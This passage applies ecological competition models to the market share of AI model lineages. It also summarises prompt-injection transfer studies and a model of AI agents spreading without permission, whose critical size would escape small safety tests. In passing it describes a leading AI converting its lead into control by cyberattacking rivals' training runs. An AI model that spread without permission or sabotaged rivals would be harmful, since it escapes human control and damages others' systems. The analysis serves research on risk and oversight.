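Ecologists call this a priority effect. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, it occurs when each competitor limits the other more than it limits itself. Suppose each lineage limits itself with a strength of 1, lineage 2 limits lineage 1 with a strength of 1.2, and lineage 1 limits lineage 2 with a strength of 1.5. Each would grow by 5 percent a week in an empty market. Lineage 1 is the stronger competitor, but a few instances of it in a market full of lineage 2 would still shrink by 5 × (1.2 − 1) = 1 percent a week. A few instances of lineage 2 in a market full of lineage 1 would shrink by 2.5 percent a week. Lineage 1 wins if it starts with more than 29 percent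 of all instances, and lineage 2 wins if lineage 1 starts with less.

### Survival of the common

Giometto, Nelson and Murray (2021), in *Antagonism between killer yeast strains as an experimental model*, tested such a threshold with two yeast strains that poison each other. If f is the first strain's share, and r₁ and r₂ measure how effectively each strain kills, then

df/dt = f(1 − f)[r₁f − r₂(1 − f)]

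The first strain gains share only if f is above r₂/(r₁ + r₂). If it kills twice as effectively as its rival, it needs to start with more than a third of the population. The researchers measured r₁ and r₂ in contests with harmless yeast, and the equation then correctly predicted what happened when the two killer strains competed.

Priority effects also occur among unengineered microbes. In *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria*, Wright and Vetsigian (2016) introduced small numbers of one strain into a large population of another, using 18 strains, most from the same soil sample. Whichever strain was common kept the other out in 63 pairs, while each strain could invade the other in only seven. Six strains tied for the top rank, and each could exclude the other five if it was there first. They concluded that "survival of the common" was nearly as widespread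 as survival of the fittest.

Evenly matched competitors may be especially prone to priority effects. *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects* (Grainger, Letten and colleagues, 2019) found them in 13 of 32 contests between yeasts that live in nectar, though only six of the 13 were statistically clear. A weaker yeast never invaded a stronger one, but it sometimes kept the stronger one out if it was there first. This happened more often in sugary nectar, which reduced the differences in fitness. Distillation might also reduce the differences between AI lineages. Once their models are about equally good, a modest advantage from being common could decide the winner.

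Starting early can help a developer even if having a large market share does not. Zou and Rudolf, in *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects*, distinguish priority effects caused by positive frequency dependence from those caused by changes in competitors' traits over time. A developer that starts a year early may have a better model simply because it has had more practice, and a latecomer can overcome that advantage by building a better one. If the leader also benefits from its share, the latecomer may need a large share of its own as well, which could require years of subsidies.

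### When does a lead widen?

A lead can also widen when lineages do each other no harm, if larger lineages grow at a faster percentage rate. Let x be a lineage's size, and suppose

dx/dt = r·x^φ

If φ is 1, doubling a lineage's size doubles its growth, so its percentage growth rate stays the same. If φ is below 1, the percentage rate falls as the lineage gets larger, and if φ is above 1, it rises. Suppose one lineage starts with a size of 2 and another with a size of 1, and r is 0.1 for both. The ratio of the leader's size to the follower's then changes as follows:

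| Time | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 4.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 51 |

With φ = 0.5, the ratio slowly approaches 1. With φ = 2, a lineage that starts at size x₀ has the size

x = 1 / (1/x₀ − 0.1t)

For the leader, the denominator reaches zero at t = 5, so its size becomes infinite. The follower has only doubled by then.

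The value of φ also determines how much a better product helps. If the follower's r is 10 percent higher than the leader's and φ is 0.5, the follower eventually overtakes the leader but settles at about 55 percent of the total. With the same advantage and a φ of 1, the follower's share approaches 100 percent. If φ is 2, a follower that starts at half the leader's size needs an r more than twice the leader's to win.

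Chemists and biologists have studied similar cases among molecules that copy themselves. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* describes strands that inhibit each other by forming pairs, which can push φ below 1. According to *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts* (2023), species with φ below 1 can share a single resource indefinitely. They can even exclude species with φ = 1, but not the reverse. The hypercycle, a ring of molecules in which each helps to make the next, is at the other extreme. According to the encyclopedia article *Hypercycle*, once one hypercycle has won, even a more efficient newcomer is very unlikely to replace it, which might be why all life uses essentially one genetic code.

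### Why nothing becomes infinite

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that improvement comes in steps, and each trip around the feedback loop takes time. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time per step approaches zero fast enough. Ord thinks this very unlikely, because each improvement takes some minimum time. Capability may also hit ceilings, such as the limits of chips, algorithms or training data.

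If growth steps have a minimum length, no lineage can reach infinite size in finite time, but one can still take over. In the example with φ = 2, suppose each lineage can grow only once per unit of time. At t = 5, the leader's size is 8.2 and the follower's is 1.8. By t = 10, the leader's size is about 1.1 million and the follower's is 6.

Ord considers it plausible that AI progress would speed up as each step of improvement took less time, continue at a steady exponential rate once the steps could get no shorter, and then level off. A leader would pull away in the first phase and stay ahead by a roughly constant ratio in the second. If all lineages faced the same ceiling, the follower would catch up in the third phase, unless the leader had already eliminated it.

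### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several can. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) found a strong tendency toward natural monopoly among developers of the most advanced models. Training a model is expensive but running it is cheap, so the average cost of each answer falls as a developer sells more. One company can also make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can, which favors a single owner but not necessarily a single lineage. Scarce talent, data and computing power also keep newcomers out. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) likewise argues that the computing needed for training favors a winner-take-all market, but it does not measure this effect.

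Suppose each lineage spends $1 billion to train a generation. Lineage A sells 2 billion units of work at a running cost of $0.50 each, and B sells 500 million at $0.30. Including training, A's average cost is $1.00 and B's is $2.30, so A can undercut B although B is cheaper to run. But if both sell ten times as much, A's average cost is $0.55 and B's is $0.50. Growth in demand therefore weakens the advantage of size unless the cost of training rises too. That cost rose for years, but several developers were still selling leading models in late 2026.

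Usage data may be a weaker source of feedback. If each doubling of data improves a model by one point on some test, a leader with twice the follower's data stays one point ahead however large the market becomes. Developers also rely increasingly on data that models generate themselves, which doesn't require customers. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), models now learn in math and coding by making attempts and finding out whether they succeeded.

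Revenue that buys chips is a stronger feedback, but it preserves a lead without widening it (φ = 1) if every developer spends the same fraction of its revenue on chips and earns the same revenue per chip. Fixed costs push φ above 1 because they take a larger fraction of a small developer's revenue. If the leader earns $4 billion, the follower earns $2 billion, and each has fixed costs of $1 billion, the leader has twice the revenue but can spend three times as much on growth. Investors can break the link between revenue and spending by financing a promising follower, as they have done for most AI developers.

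### AI that speeds up AI research

The feedback most likely to raise φ well above 1 is AI that improves AI. Chan and colleagues model a developer whose research is fully automated and whose stock of chips is fixed. If A is the quality of its software, then

dA/dt = c·A^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labor speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Averaging earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so φ is 1.39. Each doubling of quality then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times faster after about 17 months.

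Suppose two such developers have the same number of chips, but one has software twice as good. After 17 months, the leader's software has improved about 500-fold and the follower's about 21-fold, so the 2 to 1 lead has grown to nearly 50 to 1. Distillation would narrow this gap if the follower had access to the leader's outputs, but the leader could prevent that access by keeping its best models for internal use.

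These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down. The value of λ is also suspiciously high. Ord notes that λ is at most 1 in the economic theory behind the equation, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, φ would be 0.99 and the leader's advantage would hardly change, although a new estimate of λ would probably change β too. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that past estimates may credit software with gains that came from more computing power.

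Bottlenecks could also slow even fully automated research. A software-driven explosion may be impossible if useful experiments need proportionally more computing power as models get larger, and there is too little data to tell whether they do. Training runs can take three months or more. If some research tasks are hard to automate, they would also limit the speed of everything else.

AI already does a substantial share of the work. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work it completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could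 be larger if AI also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains are not yet large enough for progress to accelerate without additional people or chips, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

### From a better model to a single winner

Whether self-improvement produces one winner depends partly on how far behind the rivals are relative to how fast capability grows. If the follower is 16 weeks behind and capability doubles every 16 weeks, the leader is twice as capable. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same delay makes the leader 256 times as capable. Long training runs favor the follower, because a leader that is a few months ahead may complete only one cycle of improvement before its rival begins. Diminishing returns also favor the follower. Ord expects self-improvement to make a winner-take-all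 outcome more likely, because it widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

The leader would also have to convert its lead into control before others caught up. It could buy up chips, hire away staff or seek political support, but these might take longer than the lead lasted. Sabotaging a rival's training run by cyberattack could be much quicker. Whether the attack succeeded would depend on whether offense or defense had the advantage, and the defenders would have their own AI systems, perhaps only slightly less capable. A lasting advantage for defense would make a single winner less likely, but would also make it harder for a well-behaved AI to stop a dangerous rival.

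Rivals can also join forces. A leader with 40 percent of the world's computing power might defeat any one of three rivals with 20 percent each, but perhaps not all three together. Unlike competing yeast strains, companies and governments can see a takeover coming and form an alliance against the leader. An alliance would have little time to form if the leader's capability were doubling every few weeks.

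### A threshold for collaborating agents

Crawley and Tanaka, in their October 2026 model of AI agents that spread without permission, consider a different advantage of numbers. If agents work independently, each one's chance of adding more agents is the same however many there are. The population grows or shrinks at a constant percentage rate, and its initial size doesn't matter. If agents collaborate, a larger group may succeed where a smaller one would fail:

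τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

N is the number of agents, τ is the length of one attempt to add more, and p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt succeeds. A success adds κ agents per existing agent, and the population loses a fraction μ of its agents in each interval τ. The population grows only if p(N) exceeds μ/κ. Because p(N) rises with N, the population can have a critical size below which it dies out and above which it grows.

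In one example, a population breaks even if each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, but with 16 agents the chance is only 10 percent. Each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4 percent of its current value, so the critical size is about 463 agents. In a safety test with 16 agents, the population would shrink, and the test would not reveal the danger from a larger one. The critical size is very sensitive to how well the agents collaborate. If the benefit of collaboration (an exponent in the formula for p) were twice as large, the critical size would be only 86.

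The model assumes that agents share their work efficiently, that the mix of agents stays fixed, and that larger populations are no easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any current population is near a threshold. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents.

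The model also leaves out scarcity and competitors. Because κ is constant, the agents never run short of chips, and a population above the threshold grows forever. Its growth rate approaches (κ − μ)/τ, which doesn't depend on its size, so φ approaches 1. Two separate populations that both pass the threshold would therefore eventually grow at the same rate, and neither would displace the other.

If chips are scarce, a threshold could instead help eliminate the smaller population. When individuals benefit from the presence of their own kind, a rare and inferior competitor grows even more slowly, which makes coexistence harder (*Positive density dependence acting on mortality can help maintain species-rich communities*). Disadvantages of being common can make coexistence easier. In the model of *Density Dependence Promotes Species Coexistence and Provides a Unifying Explanation*, death rates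 that rise with population size can turn a priority effect into coexistence if resources are plentiful.

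## Does becoming common make a lineage easier to attack?

Attackers gain more from studying a popular model than an obscure one. If their attacks slow the popular model's growth enough, weaker lineages may survive alongside it, but only if the same attacks rarely work on them.

### Kill the winner

Many strains of marine bacteria live on the same scarce nutrients, although the fastest-growing strain should displace the rest. In the 1990s, the microbial ecologist T. Frede Thingstad proposed that viruses prevent this by "killing the winner". *Optimal Defense Strategies in an Idealized Microbial Food Web* explains that losses to viruses stop the fastest-growing strain from using up the limiting resource, leaving some for slower strains.

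Suppose each strain has its own specialized virus. Let B be the density of the bacteria and V the density of their virus. Viruses infect bacteria at a rate φ, each infection releases β new viruses, and viruses decay at a rate d. Then

dV/dt = (βφB − d) V

The virus population holds steady when βφB = d, so the steady density of bacteria is

B* = d / (βφ)

The bacteria's growth rate, b, does not appear in this formula. If a strain grows faster, the extra bacteria feed extra viruses, which bring the strain back to the same density. A faster-growing strain therefore supports more viruses, whose steady density is (b − c)/φ, where c is the growth the strain loses to competition.

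Xue and Goldenfeld (2017), in *Coevolution Maintains Diversity in the Stochastic "Kill the Winner" Model*, give an example with ten strains whose growth rates range from 0.75 to 1.2. With φ = 2, β = 10 and d = 0.5, every strain settles at a density of 0.025, but the fastest-growing strain supports about 60 percent more viruses than the slowest.

This balance is fragile in small populations. When Xue and Goldenfeld simulated individual bacteria and viruses, with about 25 bacteria per strain, strains died out by chance, and their viruses then died out for lack of hosts. All ten strains were gone within roughly 75 generations. When bacteria could mutate into neighboring strains and viruses could adapt to infect them, the outcome depended on the mutation rate. If mutations were very rare, the community still collapsed. At intermediate rates, different strains dominated in turn. At high rates,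 all the strains persisted near their steady densities because mutation kept recreating those that had died out.

Some field evidence supports the model, but it is limited. *Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes* reports that the bacteria that grew fastest without enemies also suffered the highest death rates from viruses and grazers.

Thingstad, Pree and colleagues (2015), in *What difference does it make if viruses are strain-, rather than species-specific?*, point out that viruses that target single strains do not directly limit a whole species. The species can still become abundant by having many strains. Similarly, if an attack works on only one model version, the developer can replace that version and the lineage can keep spreading. To protect rival lineages, attacks must work on most versions of the leading lineage but on few models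 outside it.

### When a shared enemy eliminates a competitor

Two species that never compete for food can still harm each other if the same predator eats both. The ecologist Robert Holt named this apparent competition in 1977. Holt and Bonsall (2017), in *Apparent Competition*, give a rule much like Tilman's R* rule. If a prey species grows at a rate r without predators, and each predator reduces that rate by a, the species can withstand at most

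P* = r / a

predators. The species with the highest P* can support more predators than the others can survive.

For example, suppose that lineage A grows by 6 percent a week without attackers and lineage B by 4 percent, and that every 100 attackers reduce each lineage's weekly growth by 2 percentage points. A can withstand 300 attackers but B only 200. If A's users attract 300 attackers who also attack B, then B shrinks by 2 percent a week, even if the two lineages have no customers in common. Better defenses for B could reverse the result, because if 100 attackers reduced its growth by only 1 point, B could withstand 400, and A would shrink once there were more than 300.

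Bonsall and Hassell, in *Apparent competition structures ecological assemblages*, demonstrated this effect in an experiment with two insect species and a parasitoid, an insect whose young kill their hosts. Each host persisted when alone with the parasitoid. When the parasitoid could attack both, one host died out, even though the hosts could not compete directly.

Holt and Bonsall found the same idea in a 1924 book by the mathematician Alfred Lotka. A rare fish is normally safe because catching it doesn't pay, but if a common fish keeps the boats in business, the same nets will catch the rare one. Likewise, few criminals would pay to develop an attack on a model with 10,000 users, but they might try one they had already developed for a model with 100 million.

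Two competitors that share an enemy can coexist if the one that is better at getting resources is also more vulnerable to attack. However, Marantos, Mitarai and Sneppen (2022), in *From kill the winner to eliminate the winner in open phage-bacteria systems*, found that this works only in a narrow range of conditions. In their simulations, diversity was highest when each virus infected one strain, and it fell as viruses infected more. A shared virus sometimes enabled a slow-growing strain to eliminate the fastest one, but in about 90 percent of stable communities, each virus had one main host.

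### How much must attacks differ?

Unlike a host killed by a virus, an AI model usually keeps running after a successful attack, and the victim may be a customer or a bystander. Attacks reduce a lineage's fitness only if customers leave, operators shut down instances, or the developer has to spend money on defense that would otherwise have funded growth.

An attack that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others, so each copy is exposed to every attack aimed at its lineage. If attackers choose targets in proportion to their share, the damage per copy therefore rises with the lineage's share. Suppose A's fitness would be 1 percentage point a week higher than B's without attacks, and attacks aimed at a lineage cost it 4 points times its share. Suppose also that these attacks do a fraction T as much damage to the other lineage. If p is A's share, A's remaining advantage is

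1 − 4(1 − T)(2p − 1)

If attacks on one lineage never harm the other (T = 0), A settles at 62.5 percent of the market. If they do half as much damage to the other lineage (T = 0.5), A settles at 75 percent. If T is above 0.75, B disappears, because attacks harm both lineages almost equally and B's rarity gives it too little protection.

### The software monoculture debate

Long before chatbots, security experts Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that most of the world's computers shared the flaws of one operating system, Microsoft Windows. Windows made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The experts argued that backup computers protect against random breakdowns but not against an attack that also works on the backups. They wanted governments to encourage a mixture of systems.

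In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Dave Aucsmith, Geer wrote that Microsoft's near-monopoly "draws a near-monopoly of the attacks". He later told a conference, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, that "it is the predators who force the prey to diversify". But attacks had not ended the dominance of Windows. Geer and colleagues described reasons users stayed, such as the need to exchange files with other Microsoft customers. Attackers can limit a leading lineage only if the harm they do grows faster with its share than the benefits of being common do.

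Aucsmith replied that diversity is expensive. Airlines standardize their fleets to save on maintenance, although one design defect could then ground every plane. Schneier had helped write the 2003 report, but in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) he agreed with some of the criticism. He pointed out that computers with the same operating system can have different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs, and that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion potential victims. He also thought that two operating systems offered little more protection than one, and contrasted them with the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers had grown.

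Copies of an AI model may be more alike than those computers were, since they share weights. But companies connect them to different tools and give them different permissions, so an attack that works on every copy will not do equal damage everywhere.

### Do different lineages make the same mistakes?

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result, each decision-maker may be right to choose that algorithm, but their shared errors can leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgments would. Using several lineages helps only if they make different mistakes.

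In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. Neither company had announced a connection, but the models may be related by undisclosed descent.

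Models that agree on wrong answers are not necessarily alike. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Forecasters who all answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes.

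*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines how much of the agreement between models comes from the difficulty of the questions. Suppose two models are each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58 percent of questions. But if half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95 percent of the easy ones and 45 percent of the hard ones right, this figure rises to about 70 percent, even if their errors are still independent at each level of difficulty. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

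This correction can hide real similarity too. If every model in a study has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will just look hard. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when Jo and colleagues analyzed them alone, but their correlation reappeared when the comparison included other companies' models. The researchers could not tell whether the leading models were diverse or so similar that the method could not detect it.

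### Do attacks carry over?

Tests of attacks are more relevant here than shared wrong answers. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how many different attacks it takes to make every model in a group misbehave. For a group of eight, the number can range from 1, if one attack works on every model, to 8, if each model needs its own. The search needed an average of 5.4 attacks for eight models from five developers, so many attacks were at least partly specialized.

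The average fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained all eight models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a group of ten small models, this kind of distillation reduced the group's robustness by 15 percent but the models' individual robustness by only 5 percent. Distillation can therefore help a weak lineage catch up while removing some of the protection it gets from being different. These figures depend on how well the search found attacks that work on several models, so the true figures could be lower.

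*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to mislead 13 models with instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. The researchers then tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on each of the others 44 to 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

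This asymmetry hurts poorly defended rivals of a robust leader, because they are exposed to attacks aimed at the leader as well as those aimed at them. However, only 44 of the attacks in this test came from Claude Opus 4.5. Participants could also adapt a successful attack for other models during the competition, which may have made attacks seem more transferable than they are.

### Does defense grow with size?

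A large developer can spend more on security, and one improvement can protect every copy it runs. At $1 per user, a developer with 100 million users would spend $100 million on defense, while one with a million users would spend $1 million. If attackers' budgets grow in the same proportion, the larger lineage is safer only if extra money helps its defenders more than its attackers. If the larger lineage is safer, attacks would speed up its exclusion of smaller ones.

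Microsoft's history suggests that a market leader can improve its security. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) said that the case against monoculture had assumed a company with "a culture of insecurity", but that Microsoft had since begun to take security seriously.

The evidence on AI is mixed. In the competition, the Claude and GPT families were the hardest to mislead, but the easiest to mislead was Gemini 2.5 Pro, made by Google, which is well funded. Dziemian and colleagues attribute robustness more to a family's training than to its general capability. A model's failure rate was not clearly related to how many people attacked it. But the organizers hid the models' names, so the competition could not show whether popular models attract more attackers in practice.

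Developers of open-weight lineages can publish a safer version, but they can't update the copies that other people are already running.

### Will buyers and regulators diversify?

A shared flaw can make failures much larger without making them more frequent. Imagine 100 AI agents that each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail that day is less than one in ten million. If a single shared flaw causes all their failures, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail that day. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this point with illustrative models of agents in finance.

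In both cases, each agent's owner faces the same 1 percent risk. A company that relies on one agent therefore has little reason to pay extra for an unusual lineage, even if society would benefit. A company with many agents has more reason to use several lineages, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models from different developers may still share vulnerabilities.

Insurers have a stronger incentive because one failure could lead many customers to file claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists dependence on a few model developers as one source of this risk. If insurers charged more to cover users of the most common lineage, rare lineages would gain an advantage.

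British regulators are concerned about the same dependence. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified concentration among AI suppliers as a possible systemic risk, and observers expect the government to bring major AI and cloud companies under its Critical Third Parties regime. The regime lets regulators supervise suppliers that many financial firms depend on, but it does not limit those suppliers' market share. Supervision would add to large suppliers' costs, though it could also make them more reliable and so more attractive to cautious buyers.

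## Can cycles and arms races keep several lineages going?

Ecologists call competition intransitive when it works like rock-paper-scissors, where each move beats one rival and loses to another, so none is best. Suppose lineage A takes customers from B, B from C, and C from A. All three may last together, even though one would displace the other if only two were present.

### How rock-paper-scissors works in a population

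The replicator equation describes how shares change when fitness depends on which competitors are common. If x is a lineage's share, f is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, then

dx/dt = x (f − f̄)

Suppose each lineage gains a from meeting the one it beats and loses b from meeting the one that beats it. If the shares of A, B and C are x, y and z, A's fitness is

f = ay − bz

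and the other two have matching formulas. Say A has 60 percent of the market, B and C have 20 percent each, and a and b are both 5 percentage points a week. A's gains from B then exactly cancel its losses to C. C grows by 2 percent a week because A is so common, and B shrinks by 2 percent. Once C is common, B recovers at C's expense, and A later recovers at B's.

To find the long-run outcome, multiply the three shares together. The product P = xyz is largest when the shares are equal and falls to zero if any lineage disappears. The replicator equation gives

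(1/P) dP/dt = (a − b) [1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)]

The square bracket is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise, so everything depends on a − b:

- If a exceeds b, P rises until each lineage has a third of the market. This is stable coexistence.
- If a equals b, P stays constant and the shares cycle endlessly, at least until chance eliminates a lineage.
- If b exceeds a, P falls. The swings grow until one lineage is so rare that it dies out.

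When shares are nearly equal, a full cycle takes about 22 / (a + b) weeks, which is just over four years if a and b are both 5 percentage points. Each swing is about half as large as the one before if a is 6 and b is 4, and about twice as large if a is 4 and b is 6. A four-year cycle would have had time to complete only about once since chatbots began to compete commercially.

The loss of one lineage soon leads to the loss of another. If A disappears, nothing holds B back, and B displaces C. A regulator that shut down A would therefore leave the market to B, which A had been beating.

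### Three strains of *E. coli*

In 2002, the biologist Benjamin Kerr and his colleagues tested this kind of competition with three strains of *E. coli*. One strain grew slowest because it produced a poison. Another grew fastest but was sensitive to the poison. The third resisted the poison and grew at an intermediate rate. The producer therefore killed the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the producer.

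On the surface of a plate, where bacteria mainly affected their neighbors, the strains kept displacing one another in patches, and all three survived. In a shaken flask, the producer wiped out the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced the producer. Diversity also collapsed on plates when the researchers mixed the bacteria at each transfer to a fresh plate. So rock-paper-scissors competition isn't enough by itself to maintain diversity. An online market open to any customer may be more like the flask.

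The ecologists Stefano Allesina and Jonathan Levine extended the theory to many species in 2011. They drew an arrow between every pair of species, from the loser to the winner, and calculated the shares at which gains and losses balance. With one limiting factor, the species form a ranking and the best one displaces the rest. With several, a species can rank high on one factor and low on another, so loops appear. If the results between pairs were effectively random, about half the species would survive on average, however many there were at the start, and the number of survivors would always be odd. In the basic model, the winner gains exactly as much as the loser loses, so the shares cycle and never settle.

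Three AI lineages could form a loop in the same way:

| | Price | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Middle | Best |

If buyers compare two lineages at a time and choose the one that is better on most counts, they can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This loop can't occur if a buyer converts everything into a single dollar figure for each lineage, such as the cost of a completed task, because numbers always form a ranking.

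### The Red Queen

The paleontologist Leigh Van Valen noticed that, within many groups of fossil species, old lineages were about as likely to die out as young ones. In 1973 he suggested that each species' improvements make life harder for the others, so a species must keep evolving just to hold its position. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

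Red Queen dynamics can be cyclical or escalating. In a cycle, enemies adapt to whichever type is common, which gives rare types an advantage and preserves variety. In an escalation, all the competitors get better at the same thing, and being rare doesn't help.

For example, suppose lineages A and B have equal shares and both improve by 10 points of quality each quarter. Each point of difference in quality gives the better lineage a fitness advantage of 0.1 percentage points a week. Their shares stay equal as long as both keep this pace. If B misses one quarter's improvement and then catches up completely, its share falls to about 47 percent and stays there. If B goes back to improving as fast as A but stays 10 points behind, it eventually disappears because its fitness is always lower.

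### An arms race between programs

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to run an arms race in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Players write short programs called warriors, which share a circular memory of 8,000 cells. A warrior can copy itself, scan for opponents or scatter instructions that crash any program that runs them. The last warrior running wins.

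The researchers started with one warrior and evolved a second to defeat it. They then evolved a third to do well against both, and so on, without changing the earlier warriors. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly rewrote existing warriors to try to improve them. The algorithm sorted the results by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best warrior of each kind. When the researchers kept only the best warrior overall, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

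For comparison, the researchers evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together the specialists defeated or tied 96 percent of the human warriors, but the average specialist defeated or tied only 28 percent. The researchers ran the full arms race from 96 starting points, and later warriors did increasingly well against human warriors they had not trained on.

Warriors from different runs also came to perform more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and appeared only in data combined from many runs, but it suggests that an arms race can push separate lineages toward the same niche, which would make coexistence harder.

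Kumar and colleagues also counted loops, in which one warrior defeats a second, the second defeats a third, and the third defeats the first. They found 77 percent fewer loops when each new warrior competed against as many as ten earlier champions than when it competed against only the latest. A warrior that has to beat only the latest champion may lose to an older one. AI developers usually test a new model on a wide range of old tasks and against several rivals, which should also discourage loops.

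The experiment could not test coexistence directly. Each run followed a single line of descent, and no warrior could displace another.

### Populations of language-model agents

Other experiments let AI agents compete for shares of a population. Most used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

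In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) mostly mixed agents from Google and OpenAI with ten simple strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. They began with two agents of each type and adjusted the population four times, giving more places to the types that scored best. A final tournament pitted Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models against one another and two of the simple strategies.

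Six of the seven tournaments ended with a mixture. In the seventh, each match had a 75 percent chance of ending after every round, so players had little time to punish a defector. OpenAI's agent cooperated 96 percent of the time and died out. Google's agent cooperated 2 percent of the time and took 16 of the 24 places. The other eight went to a version of tit-for-tat that begins by defecting.

The mixtures are weak evidence of stable coexistence. The researchers rounded populations to whole agents, so a type with two agents generally kept two unless its score was at least 12 percent above average or 13 percent below it. In one tournament the population never changed, and even an agent that chose its moves at random survived.

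Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, who each picked one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. The models wrote strategies for three games, and users tended to copy others who had earned more. In the games, players could pay into a common fund, help to prevent a disaster, or hold back from overusing a shared resource. Adding up the selfish and public-spirited users of each model gives these average shares after 2,000 generations:

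| Game | Players per group | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 4 | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Disaster | 4 | 37% | 17% | 47% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| Common fund | 64 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Disaster | 64 | 6% | 7% | 87% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 47% | 19% | 35% |

Each model came first in at least one setting. In groups of 64, more than 80 percent of users were selfish in every game, and the groups did badly as a result. The smaller shares don't show that the weaker models could have survived on their own, because two or three users per generation switched to a random alternative. The shares are also averages over 100 runs, so an average of 40 percent could mean a steady mixture or a near-takeover in 40 percent of the runs.

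In three other studies, the competitors were copies of the same model with different instructions, so the results are more about strategies than lineages. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran separate contests for each of four models, with 12 agents that were aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The simulation replaced agents until only one type remained, which guaranteed a single winner. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

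The starting mix also mattered. With one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive type won 24 percent of the time from an equal start and 65 percent when it began with eight of the 12 places. Chance alone would have given it 33 and 67 percent.

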